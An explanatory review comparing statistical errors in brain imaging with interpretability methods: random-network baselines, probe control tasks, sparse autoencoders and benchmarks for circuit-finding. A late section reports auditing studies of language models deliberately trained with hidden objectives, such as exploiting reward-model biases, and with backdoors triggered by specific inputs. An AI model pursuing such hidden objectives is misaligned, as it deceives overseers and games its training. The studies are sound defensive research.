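The programming error in AFNI was the reverse, minor but possibly widespread. Reimers (2016) wrote in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?* that it affected a tiny fraction of studies because fewer researchers used AFNI than the other packages. This may be an underestimate, because Eklund and his co-authors had described AFNI's correction tool as one of the most popular, and 92 of the 270 cluster studies from 2017 used simulations like the ones it runs, though some of the 92 used other programs.

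### Why 70% of findings were not false

The share of findings that are false can be much lower than the familywise error rate, which is the chance that a study reports at least one false positive. Suppose 100 studies each find ten real clusters, using settings with a familywise error rate of 70%. About 70 of the studies will also report at least one false cluster. If false clusters occur independently, the average number per study is −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. Together, the studies report 1,000 real clusters and about 120 false ones, so about 11% of their findings are false.

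False clusters may occur together. Reimers suggested that their number roughly follows a geometric distribution, in which each additional false cluster is less likely by a constant factor. Studies would then average 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, false clusters each, and 19% of the findings would be false.

The share of reported clusters that are false also depends on how many real ones the studies find. If the 100 studies are looking for an effect that does not exist, every cluster they report is false. If each finds one real cluster, and false ones occur independently, 55% of the reported clusters are false. Reimers thought that most studies report several dozen active regions, and cited an estimate by Avniel Ghuman that a typical affected study contains between 0.3 and 1.2 false ones. This is reassuring about studies that report many regions, but less so about a study whose conclusion depends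 on one small cluster.

### Why strong effects survive

A finding can survive even if its p-value turns out to be too low. In 2015, Eklund and his co-authors reanalysed scans of people doing real tasks, comparing FSL's usual method with a permutation test. One cluster did lose significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.018 under the usual method and 0.249 under permutation. For clusters of about 400 voxels at a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, p-values were 10 to 100 times higher with permutation.

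An error of this size matters most for weak results. If a cluster's reported p-value were 0.04, its true p-value would be at least 0.4. If the reported value were 0.00001, the true one would be at most 0.001, which is still significant. Across all the clusters in the comparison, the largest errors were by a factor of nearly 1,000, which would raise 0.00001 to only about 0.01.

A result that loses its significance may still be real. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues wrote that the effect in an affected study may exist and remain significant under a better method, or it may exist but be too weak for the study to detect reliably, or the finding may be a false positive. Even if it is a false positive, later studies may find the effect in a different population. The researchers recommended being most sceptical of uncorrected results and of clusters that barely passed at a threshold of 0.01.

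Nobody has counted how many of the 3,500 papers reached a wrong conclusion. Nichols said in Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump, Is the Science of fMRI Learning from Its Mistakes?* that finding out would mean checking each study individually. Russell Poldrack argued in the same article that the literature as a whole must contain real information. He had helped build a database that combined results from more than 10,000 fMRI papers, including ones with faulty methods. He said it could be used to predict fairly accurately from a brain scan whether someone was experiencing pain, happiness or fond memories. This is evidence that many published activations are real, but it gives little reason to trust any single paper.

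Jack Gallant, a psychologist at Berkeley, was much more pessimistic. He called this kind of brain mapping "completely broken" and did not think the cluster problem was its worst fault. He thought researchers too often treated a statistically significant result as an important one, which better cluster statistics would not fix.

### The correction

The researchers asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) to replace two sentences in the paper it had published. The journal first declined because the changes concerned interpretation rather than fact. Nichols then posted the correction on PubMed Commons, a forum for comments on published papers. By 19 July the journal had agreed to the correction, which it had published by 16 August.

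The journal's original reason was weak, because how many studies used a method is a factual question, and Nichols estimated that the printed number was more than ten times too high.

The corrected significance statement says that the results question the validity of "a number of fMRI studies" and may affect the interpretation of "weakly significant neuroimaging results". The original referred to neuroimaging results in general, so the new wording also addresses the mistaken idea that strong effects would disappear. A second corrected sentence, which had implied that all 40,000 studies were affected, now says that poor archiving and data sharing make it unlikely that anyone can redo the problematic analyses. The correction does not give a new estimate of how many studies were affected.

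By then the first version had spread widely. Brown and Behrmann wrote in 2017 that the overstatement and the media attention had cast doubt on fMRI and possibly even damaged cognitive neuroscience. They cited, among other examples, a New York Times article from 28 August 2016, after the correction, titled "Do you believe in god or is that a software glitch?" In *fMRI clusterf*, from December 2016, the statistician Gelman (2016) still quoted the original sentence about 40,000 studies.

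A September 2024 copy of the encyclopedia article *Functional magnetic resonance imaging* still states that a statistical bug "likely invalidated at least 40,000 fMRI studies" from before 2015. This claim is stronger than the sentence that PNAS corrected. That sentence cast doubt on the studies, but the article describes them as probably invalid, gives 40,000 as a minimum, and blames a bug for an error that came mainly from wrong assumptions about noise. One article cannot show how common the mistake still is.

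### The expertise each question needed

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson needed to understand statistics, brain scans and three software packages to measure the error rates, but finding out how many papers were affected required sampling the literature and recording which methods researchers had used. Their paper did not include such a survey. Nichols did estimate the number, but he wrote "I'm not a bibliometrician" and described the estimate as rough and its samples as perhaps fragile.

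Nichols and his co-authors could have made a similar estimate before publication. Their 2015 version already cited both surveys, including figures for the share of papers without a correction and the thresholds that users of each package had chosen. Nichols's later calculation took only a few lines of code. Similarly, in research on neural networks, showing that an interpretability method fails a test does not show how many published explanations relied on it.

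A better estimate would use one random sample from the fMRI literature, so that every factor in the calculation came from the same papers. It would also need the corrected p-value of each reported cluster, because weakly significant clusters are the most likely to lose significance under a valid test. Carp, Woo and his co-authors, and the 2017 survey counted methods and thresholds. Those counts can show how many papers used a faulty test, but not how many of their findings depended on it.

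## Random networks as a comparison for interpretability claims

An interpretability result can hold on new data and still reveal nothing about what a network learned. For example, a probe that predicts sentiment from a language model's activations may succeed only because words such as "wonderful" were in the input. Researchers can check for this by applying the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the method works equally well on the random network, training cannot explain its success.

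### Attribution maps that outline the object

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this comparison to test attribution maps, which they call saliency maps. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers one block of layers at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and measured how much it had changed. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the rest alone.

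A map that explains a network's decision should change when the weights do. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. In the experiments, plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which scores image regions using one of the network's last layers. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This method also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

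Two methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel values gave mixed results. In their maps of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The scores in the old and new maps stayed correlated if the researchers ignored whether each score was positive or negative, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The visible shape came mostly from the image. The effect is strongest for pictures with a black background, because a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero whatever the gradient is.

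Adebayo and his co-authors also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess the label of a new image. Yet guided backpropagation marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and a viewer could easily have accepted the map as an explanation. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

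*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compared saliency maps from trained and randomized networks, and concluded that some widely used methods were independent of both the network's weights and its training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objected that the result of this comparison depends on the images. If a photograph has one main object, a trained network and a random one may both give high scores to its edges. Yona and Greenfeld made images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps looked different from those of a random network.

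Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the weights, so calling it "independent" was too strong. But the original warning still applies to ordinary photographs, where a map that outlines the only object looks convincing whatever the network has learned. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and reports that the maps changed substantially when the weights were random.

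### Random labels instead of random weights

A probe can also learn a task with little help from the network it examines. If the network's activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise the label for each word.

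Hewitt and Liang call the random version a control task, and the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise almost any labelling of words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this size scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

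Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

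A control task keeps the trained network and changes the labels, so it cannot show whether a random network would do as well. Hewitt and Liang meant it to complement random-network baselines, which earlier probing studies had used.

In a control task, each word must keep the same random label wherever it appears. If the label changed with each occurrence, no probe could predict the labels in new text better than by guessing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs.

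*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised an objection to control tasks. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, predicted random part-of-speech labels with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on the real labels. This small gap made the method look like the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, because the activations contain the identity of each word, which is what the control task requires.

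A control is more informative if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The average advantage was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

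### Probing a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens with two analyses of the language model BERT with random weights. In the first, Méloux and colleagues searched its activations for correlations with sentiment without correcting for multiple comparisons. With 300 sentences from film reviews, a correlation of 0.12 was enough for a p-value below 0.05.

The second analysis is harder to dismiss because a simple probe predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing.

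The reason is that random weights do not erase the input. Before its first layer, a random BERT gives each token in the vocabulary its own random vector. Ignoring word order, let the vector c count how often each token occurs in a text of n tokens, and let each row of the matrix E be one token's random vector. The average over the text is Eᵀc/n, and a linear probe with weights w gives it the score

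w · (Eᵀc)/n = (Ew) · c/n

The right-hand side is a weighted count of the tokens in the text, where each token's weight is the product of its random vector and w. By adjusting w, the probe can learn to count "superb" in a review's favour and "awful" against it. The later random layers distort this information but leave enough for a probe to use.

To separate such results from what a network has learned, Méloux and his co-authors propose a test that resembles the permutation tests used on brain scans. The researcher applies the same method to B random networks and calculates

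p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

They tried the test on three kinds of probe. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and compared trained BERT with 20 random versions. Every layer of the trained network was much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, that means at least one of the 20 random networks did as well as or better than the trained one at any given layer. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

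For parts of speech, the trained network's middle layers still did significantly better than the random ones, but their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over guessing. Some findings can therefore pass this test while others fail.

The third experiment repeated a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had looked for signs that language models contain a map of the world. It used a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer), and only the later layers had random weights.

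A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. An earlier version of the paper gave 12% for the embeddings, which contradicted its statement that the random layers had lowered the figure. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations. The model had learned some geography in its later layers, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings of the names. The model also learned these embeddings during training, so this baseline cannot show that the model as a whole learned little geography.

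The test's p-values are coarse. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the trained network beats all of them by 25 standard deviations. If one random network ties with it, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

No result can then remain significant after a correction for the number of layers. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, so the researcher needs at least 239 random networks. The paper's title refers to the dangers of uncorrected tests. Its revised version uses 100 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is still too high to pass the corrected threshold.

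Brain-imaging researchers solve this with less computation by recording only the highest value from each permutation. To do the same with neural networks, a researcher would put the layers' scores on a common scale, take the best layer's score from each random network, and compare those scores with the best layer's score from the trained network. This is a single test, so 19 random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05.

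### Why correcting the p-values does not help

The active voxels in the dead salmon were noise. They disappeared when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and a second scan would probably have shown different ones. The probe on a random BERT, by contrast, detects real information about sentiment, which was in the input and passed through the random layers. The probe works on new sentences, and more data would only make its p-value smaller. Correcting for the number of tests cannot remove this result, and circular selection does not explain it if the researcher measures accuracy on new data.

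Comparing decoding accuracy with chance can show whether activations contain information about sentiment, but not whether the network learned to represent sentiment, because accuracy is also above chance for a network that learned nothing. Similarly, a neuroscientist with a good enough recording of the retina could tell whether someone was looking at a face or a house, but would not conclude that the retina recognises faces.

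Among the brain-imaging errors, the closest parallel is a poorly chosen null, as in cluster inference, where software compared real scans with an unrealistic model of noise. The parallel is loose because the cluster software miscalculated the answer to the right question, while comparing a probe with chance gives a correct answer to a different question from the one the researcher wanted to ask.

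Méloux and his co-authors recognise this difference. They list several ways an explanation can fail, including missing statistical corrections and a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. They say their opening example combines these two failures. But they call both "dead salmon", so readers may expect stricter statistics to solve a problem that needs a different baseline.

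The right baseline depends on the claim:

| Comparison | What it shows if the trained network's result is better |
|---|---|
| Guessing | The activations contain some information about the property |
| Random label for each word | The probe does more than memorise words |
| Random weights throughout | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random weights except in the embeddings | Training the later layers made it easier to read |
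| Partly trained copy of the network | The rest of the training made it easier to read |

Méloux and his co-authors also suggest randomly rotating the activations as a baseline. This would be a demanding test of a claim that a single neuron represents a concept, since a rotation mixes the neurons. It would be useless for testing most linear probes, which can undo the rotation and score exactly the same.

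Beating a random network is also a low standard. The null hypothesis is that the trained network is no different from one with random weights, which nobody believes about a working language model. Rejecting it shows that training affected the score, but not that the explanation is correct.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the comparison to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

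- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For each SAE, they picked 100 latents at random. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled each latent and scored the label by fuzzing, the marked-word test that EleutherAI had studied. The scores for trained and random models were similar, and both were far from the control's. On common measures of SAE quality, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations, the random models were also much closer to the trained ones than to the control.

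The latents from random models mostly responded to single tokens. One in the largest model was active on the word "tasks", and another on "small". A third was active on "Stark", in passages about Starkville in Mississippi, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. Llama labelled this latent as responding to nouns for people or entities that own something or have authority over it. Someone who read only the label might think a random network had a concept of authority.

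To measure how narrow the latents were, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each one's activity across the vocabulary:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token v. The entropy is zero for a latent that responds to only one token and log 8 for one that responds equally to eight. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Some latents in trained models had both high entropy and accurate labels, a combination that the random models lacked.

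The researchers suggest that random models give readable latents because text is already a sparse combination of features, and random layers preserve this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature strengths that are mostly zero and D holds the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features' directions differ before and after the layer, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can find them in both places. In small simulations, random networks with nonlinear layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers left open whether preserving or adding sparsity was the main cause.

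The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The revised title is about automated metrics that fail to distinguish trained transformers from random ones. The revised conclusion explicitly states that the results do not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to learn meaningful features.

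The evidence supports the narrower claim. The entropy measurements show that SAEs found different things in trained and random models, a difference the label scores did not detect. These scores can also fail to distinguish a good SAE from a poor one. When Heap and his co-authors trained a very small SAE on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, it was clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but its labels scored about as well.

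In earlier comparisons, SAEs had done better on trained networks than on random ones. In 2023, Anthropic researchers compared SAEs on a small transformer and on a version with random weights, and found the trained network's latents more interpretable. A later study of board-game models found that SAEs captured the state of the board much better when the model was trained than when it was random.

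These results are compatible with those of Heap and his co-authors because the studies measured different things. A model that reads a list of moves has to calculate where the pieces are, which a network with random weights is unlikely to do. But such a network can pass on the fact that a text contains the word "tasks" without calculating anything.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds each latent's direction. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted designs. The first fixed the decoder at random directions, and the second fixed the encoder at random weights. The third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder learn from random starting directions but required each direction to keep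 a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

On automated label scoring, one of several standard evaluations, the restricted design scored 0.87 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. In the probing test, researchers choose the single latent that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and train a probe on it. In the editing test, they replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

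| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Headline comparison | Fixed decoder | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The figures come from SAEs with somewhat different designs and numbers of active latents, so small differences between the figures mean little. The claim in the paper's abstract that its baselines match fully trained SAEs is roughly true of the main comparison, but the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen design, which is far from random.

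A soft-frozen decoder can still learn directions much closer to a concept than random ones would be. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given concept would have a similarity of only about 0.09. But a direction that keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to raise its similarity to a concept from 0 to 0.6. Good scores for this design therefore show that an SAE can do well while staying fairly close to its starting point, but they are not evidence that it can do well without learning.

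The designs with a fixed decoder or encoder are a better test of what randomness alone can do, though the other half of the SAE is still trained. They were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7. Probing accuracy was nearly the same across the designs, so of these measures it gives the weakest evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

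Korznikov and his co-authors explain the probing result by saying that among tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. This resembles the salmon's problem, but researchers normally test probes on new examples, which would rule out a match that came from noise in the first set. Such a test would not rule out a random direction that happens to point partly towards sentiment in a trained model's activations, because that direction will correlate with sentiment in new texts too.

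The same paper also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, to match the number of features, and was set to activate the correct number of them. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reconstructed about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for every data point, recovered 99.9% of the features.

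The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as in real networks. All four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

These percentages give a feature that appears once in 300,000 data points the same weight as one that appears once in 16. Under the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that recovers only the common features therefore misses less of what happens in the network than the percentages suggest. This does not make the failure in the first experiment less serious, because every feature there was equally common.

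The synthetic features were also independent of each other, unlike those in real networks. Korznikov and his co-authors present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs, and recommend their restricted designs as a baseline that new SAEs should beat.

### What random networks can compute

A dead fish has no brain activity, but a random network still transforms its input, and some of the transformations may be useful.

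In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) gave small transformers random weights and trained only the embeddings and the final step that turns activations into output. These networks learned four algorithmic tasks perfectly in each of ten random initialisations, and sometimes did better than fully trained networks of an older type. They also had interpretable attention patterns, similar to those in fully trained transformers.

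An explanation of how such a network solves its task could therefore be correct even though most of its weights are random. The networks Heap and his co-authors studied need not have contained anything similar. Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings to use whatever the random layers computed, and they generally had to train both the embeddings and the output step. Heap and his co-authors trained neither to suit the random layers. Researchers who use a random network as a baseline should still check whether it can do the task, because a mechanism found in a network that succeeds may be real.

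For circuits, researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether randomly chosen sets of components from the same trained network reproduce the behaviour as well as the proposed circuit does. Liga and colleagues similarly compared removing their "moral" attention heads with removing random ones.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned this approach into formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of the six published circuits tested, those that researchers had built into a network came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

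## Testing interpretability tools on systems whose workings are known

The 2016 cluster study was persuasive because Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson ran ordinary software on real scans in which it should have found nothing. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test on random networks. But a tool that never reports anything would pass both tests. To check that a tool can detect something real, researchers also need positive controls, cases where they know what it should find.

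Brain-imaging researchers have few positive controls because nobody can fully explain how a human brain performs even a simple task, the way engineers can for a computer chip.

### A video-game chip as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and games consoles. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, which made it possible to simulate the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only the start of each one.

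An electrical engineer explains a processor as a hierarchy. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this explanation the methods would recover.

They first simulated brain lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame:

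| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The chip's transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders, and one game may happen to need a part that the others do not use while starting up. A neuroscientist who found that disabling a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong might mistakenly call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Unlike the false positives in the salmon scan, these results would survive a correction for 3,510 tests, because the simulation is deterministic and the same 186 transistors would each stop a single game every time. The lesions correctly show that a transistor is necessary for a game, but not what it does.

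Recordings of the chip's activity were misleading too. Some transistors switched on more often when the most recently displayed pixel had a particular brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting brightness, and suspected that the pattern reflected differences between stages of the game. They also averaged activity over regions of the chip, much as an fMRI voxel combines the activity of many neurons. The averages had rhythms resembling those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

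Some analyses were partly right. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. A researcher without the wiring diagram could not have told which of the reported links were real.

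Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but neither explains how the chip processes information.

The study did not define in advance how much a method had to recover to succeed, so its negative conclusion is partly subjective. Someone hoping only to find the clock could call the last analysis a success. The lesions and the brightness recordings provide the stronger lesson, because their results looked like published neuroscience and suggested roles that the transistors did not have.

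### Is a chip a fair test?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the comparison. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some workshop attendees said they had had the same idea years earlier, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from one occasion to the next, have spare circuits that can compensate for damage, and change their own wiring as they learn. Sejnowski said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any program on the same hardware.

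Jonas and Kording had acknowledged many of these differences, but argued that many of them should make a chip easier to analyse than a brain, since a chip is small, has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time. Their argument answers the point about variability well but is less convincing about design, because a method that assumes specialised regions might work better on a brain that has them than on a general-purpose processor.

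In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, the neuroscientist Tyler Benster objected that removing a transistor either crashes a game or appears to do nothing, while damage to a brain often has subtler effects. When researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae, the fish's swimming changed by varying amounts, and damage to one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Benster also pointed out that Jonas and Kording had never tried stimulating small groups of transistors. An experimenter who sets the inputs to a few transistors and reads the output can work out which logic gate they form, and can then use the same method on a larger circuit, such as an adder.

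Jonas and Kording partly agreed. They wrote that being able to control which instructions the chip was running would have made the lesions far more informative. Their study therefore tests these methods as neuroscientists commonly use them, and better experiments on the same chip could have revealed more.

Interpretability researchers can intervene on neural networks as freely as on the simulated chip, so they can run the controlled experiments that Benster recommends. To test their tools, they also need networks whose workings they already know.

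### Networks with a built-in algorithm

One way to get a network whose workings are known is to write it by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each token as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head in the next layer averages these marks. The other two layers do nothing, so an interpretability tool that assigns them a role is wrong.

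Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Tracr reserves a separate set of dimensions for each variable in the program, so no two variables overlap, and most of the weights are zero. Lindner and his co-authors partly addressed this by training a projection that squeezes the variables into fewer dimensions, but parts that contain only zeros stay zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new networks to carry out known algorithms, using activation patching during training. Replacing the marks in the program that counts the letter "x" with those from a different text changes the program's output in a predictable way. The training penalises the network if patching the corresponding component does not change its output in the same way. A second penalty applies if patching any component outside the intended circuit changes the output.

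The second penalty turned out to be necessary because, without it, some components outside the intended circuit had large effects on the output, even though the network gave the right answers. A researcher who tested a tool on such a network would have marked the tool wrong for finding components that did affect the output.

The collection has 86 networks, including one that implements a simplified version of the circuit for finding indirect objects. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the others for their main comparison of circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which tests connections one by one and discards those that make little difference, clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had left it unclear which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, a faster method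 that estimates the effects of patching from gradients, did poorly, but a variant that averages gradients over several points between two inputs was a strong competitor to ACDC.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses ordinary trained language models. One part tests whether methods can find the components or connections that matter for a task, and the other tests whether they can find where a network stores a particular variable. On the second part, a supervised method did best, and the latents of sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons. Nobody designed the circuits in ordinary models, so the benchmark mostly scores a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Using ordinary models makes the test more realistic than InterpBench, but the correct answers are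 less certain.

### Language models with something to hide

Researchers can also train a language model to behave badly in a specific way and test whether investigators who have not been told about the behaviour can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

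The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. This suggests that greater access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped, because the successful teams had both. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

Later tests replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times with different tools. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that direct questions do not reveal. Tools for examining a model's internal activity sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts generated by another model. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

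In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic reported a better result for an internal tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool uses two copies of a language model. One learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the vector from the description. On a benchmark that requires a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data, which an outside auditor may never see.

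The training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truth or readability, so a description could be rewarded while containing false statements. The hidden-behaviour test is valuable because it checks whether the descriptions lead an investigator to the right answer.

Single neurons may also be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a trigger. This method needs the original model but no sparse autoencoder. In a separate test, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

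### Testing the tests for sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real language model, so researchers compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) using indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the scores in SAEBench, the most widely used collection.

Two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as ones where all the doctors are men, then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether this harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for other professions.

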